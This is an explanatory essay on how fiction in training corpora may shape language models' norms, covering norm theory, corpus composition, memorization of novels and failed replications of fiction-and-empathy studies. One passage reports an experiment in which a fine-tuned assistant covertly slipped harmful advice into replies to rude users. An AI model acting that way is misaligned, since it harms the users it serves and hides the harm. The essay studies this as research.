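# What language models learn about social and moral norms from fiction in their training data

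## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, which includes novels and short stories, many of them about murder, fraud or betrayal. Researchers want to know what models learn from fiction about how people behave and how they ought to behave, and whether any of it affects what the models do when companies use them as assistants.

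Suppose someone gives a model the opening of a scene in which Mara, who is behind on her rent, finds a wallet on the seat of a night bus, with four hundred dollars and a driving licence inside. In the model's continuation, Mara glances at the driver, pockets the notes and drops the wallet in a bin at her stop.

It is hard to say what this continuation shows about norms. The model may have learned that people who find wallets usually keep the cash, or only that characters in stories do, since a story in which Mara hands the wallet to the driver would end within a paragraph. The model may even be relying on the rule against keeping other people's property, because the scene has tension only if Mara is doing something wrong. Under any of these readings, we still would not know what the same model would do if it came across a stranger's bank details in a shared folder while working as somebody's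 assistant.

### What people do and what people approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of the word "norm". A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do, and an injunctive norm is what they think one ought or ought not to do. Descriptive norms influence people by supplying information: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Injunctive norms influence people through the prospect of approval or punishment. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly approve of what people mostly do.

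The psychologists separated the influence of local habits from that of general disapproval in an experiment in a hospital parking garage. They put a handbill under each windshield wiper and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. On a floor the researchers had littered, 41 percent of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11 percent on a clean floor. General disapproval of littering was the same in both conditions, and only the evidence about local habits differed. When a member of the research team drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in plain view, the gap widened to 54 percent on the littered floor and 6 percent on the clean one.

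People can also be badly wrong about descriptive norms, such as what others do with lost wallets. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues turned in more than 17,000 wallets at institutions in 355 cities and recorded whether staff contacted the owner. Staff reported 40 percent of the wallets with no money and 51 percent of those with the local equivalent of $13.45. The University of Michigan puts the figure at 72 percent for wallets with a large sum. Neither laypeople nor professional economists had predicted that staff would report wallets with more money more often. "We mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish," Cohn told the University of Zurich. As Scientific American noted, the experiment cannot show what passersby do with a wallet they find on the street, a limit that matters for Mara. Still, how often people return wallets, how often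 people think others return them, and how often characters in stories return them can all differ. A language model's training text probably contains far more about the beliefs and the stories than about how often people actually return wallets.

Several injunctive norms can apply to the same situation. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to write down the everyday rules that a situation brings to mind, and collected 292,000 rules. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote rules against injuring people, stealing and betraying a friend, but also a rule that it is OK to want revenge. The collection reflects English-speaking North America. Forbes and colleagues call their rules "descriptive" because the rules record judgments that people hold, but in the terms of Cialdini and colleagues, a rule such as "it is rude to run a blender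 at 5am" is injunctive.

### Fiction and narrative

Fiction is text that author and reader both understand is not offered as factually true, at least in large part. The definition comes, lightly adapted, from Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, and it turns on a shared understanding. Falsehood alone will not do. A physics textbook with mistakes in it is still a textbook, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019). In 1980 the journalist Janet Cooke published "Jimmy's World" in the *Washington Post* as reporting, won a Pulitzer Prize for it, and returned the prize after it emerged that she had made much of it up. On the definition above this was a fraud and not a short story, because Cooke offered it as fact. (The philosopher Harry Deutsch disagrees and regards it as fiction in disguise.)

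Wording also can't settle whether a text is fiction, because every feature of style or grammar that philosophers and linguists have proposed as the mark of fiction also appears in nonfiction. *Fiction as a Genre* (Friend, 2012) argues that whether a work is fiction depends on a cluster of features, none of them essential, and on facts about the work's origins, such as the category its author intended for it. The category changes how people read the work. James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces*, a first-person account of drug abuse, caused outrage that it would not have caused as a novel, because Frey had published it as nonfiction.

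A text's fictional frame is the set of cues, in or around the text, that mark it as invented. Some of these cues appear only outside the text, such as on a novel's cover or in the publisher's catalogue, so a training corpus can easily include a chapter without most of them.

Narrative data is training text that tells a story, whether invented or true, so fiction is one part of it. Abbott's minimal definition of narrative, in *Defining narrative*, is the representation of an event or a series of events. *NarraBench* (2025), a framework for testing how well models handle stories, defines it more strictly as someone telling someone, for some reason, that someone did something at some place and time, and why. Ernest Shackleton's memoir of his failed Antarctic expedition satisfies both definitions, and a court report can too.

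### How developers turn text into an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first gather text from across the internet, filter it and strip out duplicates, work that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as data collection and curation. Then comes pretraining, the longest stage, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each fragment of a word). For the opening of *Moby-Dick*, the probabilities multiply like this, where the bar means "given":

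p(Call me Ishmael) = p(Call) × p(me | Call) × p(Ishmael | Call me)

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) use the same phrase to explain how older language models obtained such numbers. Those models counted how often "Call" was followed by "me" rather than "you" or "the" in a collection of writing. A large language model is a neural network, a web of adjustable numerical weights, rather than a table of counts. Training adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable.

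This training produces a base model, whose output follows the statistics of its training text. If characters in scenes like Mara's keep the money in seven stories out of ten, a well-trained base model should have Mara keep it about seven times in ten.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a particular character. Developers train it further on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and reward the replies they want while penalizing the ones they don't (reinforcement learning). *The Assistant Axis* (2026) says that a base model can play many characters, like an actor, and that post-training teaches it to play one of them, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

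### Knowing a norm, writing it and keeping it

A trained model may know that a norm exists, in the thin sense that it can state the rule and apply it when asked. Tests of this are direct. An item from *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the norm that people should repay their debts, describes Mark, who owes a great deal, and has the model choose the morally better of two actions. The model picks the one in which Mark works to pay the money back. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) similarly has models choose between keeping the cash in a found wallet and looking for the owner, then raises the pressure by adding a stranger who wants the wallet and turns to threats.

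Whether a model represents a norm is separate from whether it tends to write characters who keep or break that norm. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reproduces a passage that a base model completed. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. The passage makes sense only if David owes Linda something, so a model that writes disloyal characters may still represent loyalty well.

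What a model writes also depends on the text that comes before it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) had models write stories from neutral openings, such as a person gaining access to a large amount of private information. It placed a few example stories before each opening to establish what sort of person the character would be. A single continuation of Mara's scene may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

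Finally, a model may tend to follow the norm when it acts as an assistant. In the same experiment, the researchers needed example stories with bad characters, but the leading models routinely refused to write them, so the team drafted the stories with a small model that someone had modified not to refuse. These refusals show how the leading models behave as assistants, but reveal little about whether the underlying networks could write a convincing villain.

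The three can vary independently. A crime novelist can know the law on theft, write about thieves all day, and hand in every wallet she finds. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) describes a story by GPT-4 in which three friends find treasure and report it to the town authorities. When questioned about the story, GPT-4 answered that readers would expect the friends to report the treasure, but in reply to another question it said the reporting was the most surprising thing in the story. The model had written honest characters without a consistent grasp of what readers expect characters to do. The researchers assumed readers would expect the friends to keep the treasure, which is a judgment about stories and may be a poor guide to how real people behave.

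### The case for curating stories

Curation is choosing what enters a training corpus, by removing, down-weighting, labelling, rewriting or adding text. The argument for applying it to narrative data has five premises:

1. Models train on much fiction.
2. Fiction overrepresents conflict, deception and wrongdoing.
3. Models take norms from what stories depict.
4. Those norms carry over into an assistant's conduct.
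5. Curation would help, at an acceptable cost.

The claim about quantity is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because developers have trained models on novels since the first GPT model in 2018.

An event is overrepresented when it is more frequent in a body of text than in the life the text portrays. Establishing this requires counting the event in both the stories and the world, and the second count is usually harder. It also requires a comparison with other writing, because all writing mentions the unusual more often than the ordinary, a tendency known as reporting bias. Newspapers, for example, don't report that a wallet wasn't stolen. If news and memoir overrepresent the same events as much as novels do, removing the novels from the training data would change little.

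The claim that models take norms from what stories depict can mean two things, because Cialdini and colleagues distinguish what people commonly do from what people approve of. A model could come to overestimate how often people steal without judging stealing any differently, particularly as a story can show a theft and condemn it. Fiction might also affect a model less if the model discounts what it learns from text that it can recognize as invented. People do not always manage this. Wimmer and colleagues discuss a proposal that readers sometimes forget whether they learned something from life or from a novel, and then apply the novel's rules to life.

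Linking stories to an assistant's conduct requires an idea of where the assistant comes from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the corpus and that its values come from whatever those fragments contain. Marks and colleagues hold a version of this view. If it is right, Mara and David are among the speakers from whom the assistant is assembled.

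One experiment gives some reason to take the worry seriously. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which was already an assistant, on 6,000 short stories about human characters, none of which mentioned an AI. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character is insulted and begins slipping harmful advice into friendly replies. After this training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the figure for rude users was 0.9 percent. But these were brief, nearly plotless stories generated for the experiment, and the model was trained on them in concentrated form at the very end of its training. A novel in a pretraining corpus is one of an immense number of documents, and all of post-training comes after it.

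Whether curation would help depends largely on the kind of curation. Marks and colleagues regard the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models for an AI and want developers to add stories about AIs that behave admirably to the training data. Removing or down-weighting existing fiction is a different proposal with different drawbacks, which are the subject of the rival argument.

### The case for fiction as social training

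The opposing argument begins with human readers. Psychologists use the term social cognition for how people perceive, interpret and respond to others. It includes theory of mind, which is working out what others believe, want, intend or feel, and empathy, which is sharing and understanding their emotions. Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley proposed in 2008 that fiction exercises these abilities in particular. In their model, as Wimmer and colleagues summarize it, a story simulates the social world. Readers can safely take up a character's point of view because the events are invented. The story also simplifies social life, which makes its rules easier to see than they are in real life. People who read many such stories should therefore get better at understanding others.

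The argument then extends to machines. An assistant has to work out what a user wants, notice distress and anticipate how a remark will be received, and fiction is full of people doing these things. Many model developers seem to hold a similar view. Roland and So report that engineers commonly believe the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social phenomena, and add that this belief has gone mostly unexamined. On this view, a developer who removes some of the novels to get rid of the scheming also loses some of the best available material on how minds work, including deceitful ones.

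Someone who accepts this argument can still grant that fiction exaggerates wrongdoing, and even that some of the exaggeration reaches the assistant. The dispute would then be over whether curation does more harm than good. The argument does, however, extend a claim about people to models, and it may apply to models more or less strongly than its proponents expect. A human reader can check a novel against years of family, school and work. A model trained on text has no such experience, so fiction might be more valuable to it, as the nearest substitute, or more misleading. A person can also understand others well and treat them badly, as swindlers do, so a model could gain the understanding that proponents of the argument hope for and still pick up the habits that advocates of curation fear.

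## How much fiction models are trained on, and which kinds

The first GPT model learned English almost entirely from novels. No recent model with published training data has nearly as high a share of fiction. Stories, poems and song lyrics together make up about two percent of the web text that now dominates pretraining. But corpora have grown so much that a recent model probably learns from far more fiction than the first GPT did. Nobody outside the companies knows how much fiction is in the training data of the commercial models that most people use.

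### BookCorpus and Books3

The novels came from BookCorpus, which researchers in Toronto and at MIT had originally assembled to match film subtitles to passages in books. They downloaded free ebooks of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, and reported 11,038 titles with about 985 million words. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, audited the files and found only 7,185 different books. The rest were duplicates, often the same book in several genre folders. Romance made up 26 percent of the files, compared with 16 percent of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. Fantasy came next at 14 percent, then science fiction at 7.5 percent. There were 600 titles in the folder for vampire books and 330 in the one for "literature".

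The researchers apparently never asked the authors, one of whom later said that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

Convenience seems to explain much of the early reliance on novels. According to Roland and So, computational linguists liked BookCorpus because it contained full texts with the sentences in order. The Google team that built BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, copied many of GPT's specifications, including the dataset, and added Wikipedia. Roland and So call the use of novels "a striking historical accident". Developers kept using books as models grew. Akkus, Djakovic and Marquardt (2023), in *Multimodal Deep Learning*, list five corpora used to train GPT-3, two of which have the uninformative names Books1 and Books2.

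Books3 was much larger, with 101 gigabytes of text from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. It was part of the Pile, an open collection of 22 datasets assembled by the research group EleutherAI. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) write that they included books because they are "invaluable for long-range context modeling research and coherent storytelling", but they did not report how much of Books3 was fiction. In an August 2023 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the journalist Alex Reisner described extracting ISBNs from roughly 190,000 entries and matching more than 170,000 of them to an online book database. He found that about one-third were fiction. Meta trained its first LLaMA model on these books, which include work by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith.

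Books3 supplied 12 percent of the text that a model would see in one run through the Pile. A third of its titles are fiction, so if novels are about as long as nonfiction books, its fiction came to around 4 percent of that text. An enlarged version of BookCorpus added 0.75 percent. Older books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts, added another 2.2 percent, not all of it fiction. In total, fiction in book form made up between 5 and 7 percent, not counting film subtitles or any stories on web pages.

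BookCorpus and Books3 were used to train models from 2018 to 2023, and neither shows what a developer would use in 2026.

### What open corpora contain now

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few capable recent models with a fully documented corpus. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Web pages supplied 76 percent of them, academic PDFs 14 percent and computer code 7 percent, and most of the remainder was mathematics. Pretraining included no separate source of books, so most of whatever fiction the model learned from must have come from the web.

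In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by topic and by format. Creative writing, a format that includes short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9 percent of the tokens. The topic "Literature" made up 4.9 percent, but it is a poor measure of fiction because it includes literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while stories are classified by their subject. A book excerpt describing a first date, for example, counts as "Social Life". The 1.9 percent is an estimate, because the sorting was done by a small model that imitated a larger one. For the format it handled worst, the small model matched the larger model's confident labels only about 80 percent of the time.

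Developers rarely train on web text in its natural proportions. They filter it for quality, or adjust the mix until small test models do well on chosen benchmarks, and either step can change the amount of fiction several times over. Wettig and colleagues measured the effect of two popular filters and of mixes tuned for two tests, MMLU (exam-style questions) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense):

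| How the web text was selected | Creative writing, share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Basic cleaning only | 1.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational value | 1.3% |
| DCLM-fasttext, a filter for text resembling chatbot conversations | 5.4% |
| Mix tuned for MMLU | 0.4% |
| Mix tuned for HellaSwag | 1.0% |
| Mix tuned for both tests | 0.3% |

Most of these methods favour explanatory text, such as tutorials and academic writing, and reduce the share of fiction. The DCLM filter is the exception and nearly triples it, perhaps because people often ask chatbots for stories. Filters can have these effects even if their developers didn't intend to change how much fiction the data contains.

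The Olmo 3 team used both kinds of selection. It tuned its mix on benchmarks that emphasized science, mathematics and code, which greatly increased the share of scientific and software pages. It also scored pages with a quality filter modelled on DCLM's, which might have had the opposite effect. The team sorted pages by topic but not by format, so its report has no figure for stories. It also discarded web documents above a certain length, which may have excluded some novels posted as a single page.

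Even a small share of such a corpus is a lot of text. At the lowest figure in the table, 0.3 percent, Olmo 3's 4.5 trillion tokens of web text would contain about 13 billion tokens of creative writing, roughly ten times the size of BookCorpus. At 1.9 percent, it would contain 86 billion.

Some of this is probably fan fiction, in which amateurs write new stories about existing characters. For *Trigger Warnings* (2022), Wolska, Schröder and colleagues crawled Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, and collected nearly 7.9 million works. Writers had labelled 571,525 of these as containing graphic violence, although the site lets them decline to use its warnings. The works in the samples used for the paper's experiments averaged between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. Those samples were not chosen to be typical, but if that average held across the site, the archive would contain 60 to 80 billion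 tokens. There seems to be no published figure for how much of it ends up in the web crawls that developers use.

Old books are another source and carry less legal risk. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released 983,004 public-domain volumes (242 billion tokens) from Harvard Library, covering literature, law, philosophy, science and other subjects. The initial licence is noncommercial. Nearly nine in ten of the volumes with a usable date in the full Harvard collection are from 1820 to 1920. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the texts. Replacing modern novels with these books would change both the amount of fiction in the training data and the period the norms come from.

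### Why share of tokens is a poor measure

How much a model learns from novels depends on more than their share of the corpus, partly because training repeats some datasets more than others. A single run through the Pile included the ordinary web pages once, Books3 one and a half times and the Gutenberg books two and a half times. Repetition raised Gutenberg's share from 1.3 percent of the stored text to 2.2 percent of the training text. It barely changed Books3's share, because one and a half passes was about the average for the whole collection. Gao and colleagues published these numbers, but developers who report only the size of each dataset leave them out.

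Repetition has recently become more selective. The Olmo 3 team first removed duplicate web pages, which cut the number of documents by 75 percent, and then repeated the pages that its quality filter had scored highly. Training could therefore include a high-scoring story several times and omit a low-scoring one.

Pieces of famous novels also appear all over the web. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) searched online for random ten-word phrases from novels. Phrases from the first Harry Potter book returned an average of 3,074 Google results each, and phrases from *The Hunger Games* returned 92. Many of the results for books still in copyright came from Goodreads, where readers post favourite quotations, and from study sites such as Quizlet and LitCharts. Removing duplicates only partly evens out the differences between books. Olmo 3's method caught repeated strings of 500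 bytes or more, about 80 words of English, so a shorter quotation can remain in the data any number of times. A model could also learn what happens to Winston Smith, and what the reader should think about it, from a plot summary of *1984* for students, which nobody would classify as creative writing.

### Which novels models remember

Because popularity matters so much, researchers have tried to find out directly which novels a model knows. In 2023, Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 571 works of English-language fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, each containing exactly one name, hid the name, and asked the model to supply it. In one passage, a man and his family go out to plant yams after heavy rain, and GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. The passages contain almost no clues to the missing name. A member of the team who tried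 without looking anything up scored zero, and answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6 percent.

GPT-4 got 98 percent of the names right in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 percent in the first Harry Potter book and 57 percent in *1984*. The average was 24 percent for novels from before 1923 and 23.5 percent for science fiction and fantasy. Every other category was much lower, with horror at 5 percent, romance and crime at 2.9 percent each, and novels by Black authors lowest at 1.7 percent. Of the twenty in-copyright books with the highest scores, twelve were science fiction or fantasy, including *Dune*, *Fahrenheit 451* and *A Game of Thrones*.

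The more often a novel's phrases appeared on the web, the better GPT-4 tended to have memorized it. The correlation with the number of Google results was 0.74 for older books and 0.37 for newer ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the web results and the memorization, since a widely read book gets more copies, quotations and study guides.

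These results don't match the genre counts well. Romance was the largest genre in BookCorpus, but GPT-4 could recall hardly any of the romance novels in the test. A list of files would have misled a developer who wanted to know which fictional worlds a model had absorbed in detail. Many of the novels GPT-4 recalled best are about tyranny, war or murder, which may matter for the claim that fiction overrepresents wrongdoing, but they also include *Emma* and *Anne of Green Gables*, which are about none of these.

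A model that can recite a book isn't necessarily influenced by it, and Chang and colleagues say that any account of how the values in memorized novels affect a model's behaviour is speculative. They did find one sign that well-known books affect a model's answers about other books. When GPT-4 gave a wrong name for a passage from another novel, the name was more likely to belong with the books it had memorized than with those it hadn't.

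GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test covered only English. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) reports a similar pattern for works in the tradition of Pygmalion, in which a human creates an artificial person and often falls in love with it. GPT recognized only some of the literary works available online, but it had memorized every film and television script the study tested. Later studies look for memorized passages longer than a single name, both in models that anyone can download (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025)) and in commercial ones (*Extracting books from production language models* (2026)).

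### What outsiders cannot find out

Tests of memory cannot reveal the contents of a closed model's corpus. If GPT-4 knows a name from *Dune*, it may have trained on the whole novel or on many quotations from it. If it doesn't know the name, the novel may still have been in the corpus, since models don't memorize everything they train on. Such tests also can't show what share of the corpus was fiction, how many times the model trained on it, or which stories the developer filtered out. *Beyond Math* (2024), a study of how models reason about stories, calls GPT-4o's training data "fundamentally unknowable" because OpenAI has not disclosed it. The same applies to any model whose developer keeps its corpus secret, so the first premise of the case for curation is hard to check for the assistants it is meant to cover.

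Copyright lawsuits have revealed a little about what models are trained on. The Atlantic (2025) uses court records to describe how Meta's staff looked for text for Llama 3. They believed they needed a huge amount of high-quality writing to compete with ChatGPT, and they talked to several companies about licensing books and research papers. One research scientist wrote in an internal chat that a possible deal "seems unreasonably expensive", and the staff considered using pirated copies instead. The messages are good evidence that a leading developer badly wanted books, but weaker evidence about fiction, because the staff discussed novels, other books and research papers together as good writing in bulk.

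## Whether reading fiction improves people's social cognition

Psychologists have good evidence that people who have read a lot of fiction over their lives score slightly higher on tests of empathy and theory of mind than people who have read little. They have shakier evidence that people score slightly higher just after reading a short piece of fiction, and they have not shown that fiction makes anyone lastingly better at understanding others. The argument that fiction works as social training relies on these findings, but many of them provide little evidence about language models, which learn from stories under very different conditions.

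### What the simulation theory predicts

Jane Austen's *Emma* illustrates what Mar and Oatley mean by a simulation of social life. A reader must keep track of what Mr Elton wants, what Emma wrongly believes he wants, and what Emma has persuaded her friend Harriet to hope for. A reader who misjudges Mr Elton faces no consequences, and the novel leaves out most of the irrelevant detail that would make the pattern hard to see in a real village.

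The theory predicts that invented stories will help more than true ones. Other psychologists expect any story about people to help, a view that Wimmer and colleagues also attribute to Mar's own later work. If stories help by giving readers practice, people who read more should also gain more, and the gains should last.

Mar also distinguishes two ways stories could improve social cognition. Readers might learn information from the content, such as how jealous people tend to behave, or they might strengthen the mental processes they use to understand the story, much as doing sums improves arithmetic.

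A good test would have people read novels or memoirs for months and then measure how well they understand those around them. Most experiments have instead given people one short text and tested them straight afterwards.

### The 2013 experiments

The psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano published the best-known of these experiments in *Science* in 2013. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading* reprints their paper with notes for students. They argued that only literary fiction has the effect. In their account, popular fiction has consistent, predictable characters, while literary fiction leaves gaps that readers must fill by working out what the characters think and feel. They had no way to measure how literary a text was, so they relied on prize juries' judgment.

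In the first of five experiments, 86 people were randomly assigned to read either a literary story, by an author such as Chekhov or Don DeLillo, or a magazine article. The articles had titles such as "How the potato changed the world" and "Bamboo steps up", so the literary group probably also read far more about what individual people were thinking. The experiment therefore could not show whether it mattered that the stories were invented. The other four experiments compared literary with popular fiction. One used extracts from National Book Award finalists and from Amazon bestsellers such as *Gone Girl*, and the rest used prize-winning short stories and older genre stories, including a detective story by Dashiell Hammett. These four had between 69 and 356 participants, and two included a group that read nothing.

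Most of the evidence came from the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at 36 photographs of the area around an actor's eyes and pick which of four words fits the actor's mental state. For one photograph, the choices are "irritated", "comforting", "bored" and "playful" (the correct answer). *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind* (Van Kuijk et al., 2018) pooled the three experiments that compared literary and popular fiction on this test. People who read literary fiction averaged 26.1 correct answers, compared with 24.5 for those who read popular fiction.

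The test measures how well someone can match an expression to a word. Many researchers treat it as a test of theory of mind, but Wimmer and colleagues class it as emotion recognition, a basic part of empathy. It doesn't require people to work out what someone else believes, spot a lie or predict what someone will do next. Scores also depend heavily on vocabulary, since a person who reads the face correctly still loses the point if they don't know the word. The 36 items fit together poorly enough that they may not measure a single ability. *Fiction Stories and Social Cognition* makes the related criticism that studies in the field often rely on a single measure.

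Tests of reasoning about beliefs gave weaker results. Kidd and Castano found no effect on a false-belief task in either of the two experiments that included it, possibly because nearly everyone did well. They then tried a cartoon task called the Yoni test, in which people use a character's gaze and a short sentence to work out what he is thinking of or wants. In the largest experiment, readers of literary fiction did better than readers of popular fiction on the easier items only, with 98 percent correct against 96 percent.

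Van Kuijk and colleagues also had doubts because three of the four comparisons between literary and popular fiction gave p-values close to 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. When an effect is real, very small p-values should be more common than ones just under 0.05. Several p-values close to the threshold can occur when researchers report only the analyses that gave significant results, though this doesn't prove that Kidd and Castano did so. Van Kuijk and colleagues concluded that the four results together provided little or no evidence of an effect, and decided to repeat the largest experiment.

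### Attempts to repeat the result

*Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero, Weisberg and colleagues, 2016) combined replication attempts by three other research groups. They randomly assigned 792 people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Although the groups used the original passages, the literary readers scored no higher on theory of mind than anyone else. Lifetime reading, measured with the Author Recognition Test, did predict scores. In that test, people pick out the real authors from a list in which half the names are fake.

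Samur, Tops and Koole (2018), in *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?*, ran four experiments with a total of 1,006 people, again using the original literary texts and the eyes test. They preregistered one as a direct replication, committing to its method in advance. Literary fiction had no effect in any of the four experiments. Camerer and colleagues also included the 2013 paper in their 2018 attempt to repeat 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. According to FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an online record of replications, the replication failed in the first round and still failed after the team collected more data.

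Van Kuijk and colleagues did find the effect. They recruited 558 people online, kept 393 after exclusions, and found that people who read literary fiction scored 1.4 points higher than those who read popular fiction, close to the original difference. But participants had picked one of six identically described versions of the study, so the assignment wasn't random. The literary group also spent longer on each page, and people who spent longer tended to score higher, although adjusting for reading time hardly changed the result.

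The same team published these data in a Dutch journal in 2015, with different exclusions, and found no effect. The main difference was the rule for excluding people who read too fast. In 2015 the team removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any page, while in 2018 they followed the original paper and removed only those who averaged less than 30 seconds per page. Van Kuijk and colleagues admit that the stricter rule is arguably better, because someone who skips a page hasn't read the story. So the clearest successful replication fails under a reasonable change to one exclusion rule.

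They also put the published results side by side:

| Study | People compared | Literary fiction, score out of 36 | Popular fiction, score out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2013 paper, experiments 3 to 5 | 408 | 26.13 | 24.50 |
| Panero and colleagues | 494 | 26.24 | 26.05 |
| Samur and colleagues, three experiments | 440 | 27.33 | 27.43 |
| van Kuijk and colleagues | 393 | 27.62 | 26.26 |

In the combined studies, literary fiction had an advantage of 0.79 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 1.66. The interval barely includes zero, so there may be no effect.

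Kidd and Castano objected that the Panero team had kept people who hadn't really read the texts and people who had skipped the Author Recognition Test, and that random assignment had failed. After they corrected for these problems, literary readers scored significantly higher than popular readers. The Panero team replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves...* (2017) that this reanalysis still did not reproduce the pattern reported in the original paper, where literary fiction also beat the other conditions. They added that they had never set out to prove that literary fiction has no benefit.

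People who don't read a story can't benefit from it, so including them in the analysis would hide a real effect. But people who give up on a difficult story may differ from those who finish it, so removing them after random assignment can make the groups differ in more than what they were assigned to read.

Kidd and Castano (2019), in *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind*, then reported three preregistered replications of their own. One succeeded, and they describe the other two as "uninformative" failures, meaning the results were not significant but couldn't rule out an effect large enough for the original study to have detected. They also measured how much weight readers gave to a person's intentions when judging an action. Literary fiction increased this weight in one experiment, made no significant difference in another and decreased it in the third.

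*Reading Literary Fiction and ToM*, the supplement to these experiments, reports that in the first one, what people read made almost no difference to their eyes test scores if they had average scores on the Author Recognition Test. Among people who recognized many authors, those who read literary fiction scored 27.7 on the eyes test and those who read popular fiction scored 26.2. Among people who recognized few, those who read literary fiction scored 23.2, about two points below those who read nothing, but random assignment to the no-reading group had failed, so this comparison may mean little. Perhaps literary fiction helps only people who already know how to read it. *Three labs just failed to replicate the finding* (Fradera, 2016) reports a similar suggestion from the Panero team, that the effect might depend on verbal intelligence or on whether someone reads deeply or skims. These ideas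 are plausible, but researchers proposed them after the main effect had failed to appear, so they need separate tests.

FORRT counts four failed replications, one mixed and one successful. The successful one and one of the failures come from the two analyses of the Dutch team's data. These results give little reason to expect that reading a few pages of prize-winning fiction will noticeably change a reader's score.

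### What the pooled studies show

A single study can easily miss a small effect, so psychologists also combine studies in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise ones. Wimmer and colleagues summarize two early examples. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved social cognition by g = 0.15. Here g is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations, and 0.2 usually counts as small. Mumper and Gerrig (2017) combined 30 studies of lifetime reading and found that reading fiction correlated with theory of mind at .21 and with empathy at .07, compared with .09 and .05 for nonfiction.

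Wimmer and colleagues then carried out the largest analyses so far, which also covered cognitive abilities other than social cognition. In 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants, reading fiction produced an average benefit of g = 0.14 (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21). In 114 studies with about 30,500 participants, the average correlation between lifetime fiction reading and cognitive scores was .16, so differences in fiction reading account for less than 3 percent of the variation in scores.

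A g of 0.14 is easier to picture as a contest between two people. Suppose that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and that someone picks one fiction reader and one member of the control group at random. The probability that the fiction reader has the higher score is

P = Φ(g / √2) = Φ(0.14 / 1.414) ≈ 0.54

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The fiction reader would win 54 times out of 100, when a coin toss would give 50. On the eyes test, where scores typically vary by four or five points, an effect of this size is a little over half a point.

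The averages conceal some differences between abilities. An asterisk marks results that differ significantly from zero, and a dash marks abilities that one of the analyses did not report separately:

| Outcome | Effect of reading fiction in experiments (g) | Correlation with lifetime fiction reading (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.16* | .11* |
| Theory of mind | 0.15* | .09* |
| Moral cognition | 0.08 | .08 |
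| Judgments about other groups | 0.14 | .10* |
| Knowledge | 0.11 | – |
| Verbal ability | – | .43* |
| General cognitive ability | – | .26* |
| Creativity | – | .14* |
| Other thinking processes | 0.25 | .15* |

In the experiments, only empathy and theory of mind improved significantly. But the differences between outcomes were not significant, so the experiments don't show that fiction helps social cognition more than it helps other outcomes, such as knowledge.

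The choice of control group mattered more. Fiction had an effect of 0.23 compared with reading nothing, but only 0.10 compared with reading nonfiction, so some of the benefit seems to come from reading of any kind. Compared with watching fiction, the effect was 0.31, though this figure comes from only 14 comparisons. If that figure is right, it counts against the idea that stories help regardless of medium. The advantage over nonfiction fits Mar and Oatley's theory, but the fiction in these experiments was nearly always narrative, and Wimmer and colleagues could not separate the effect of invented content from the effect of narrative.

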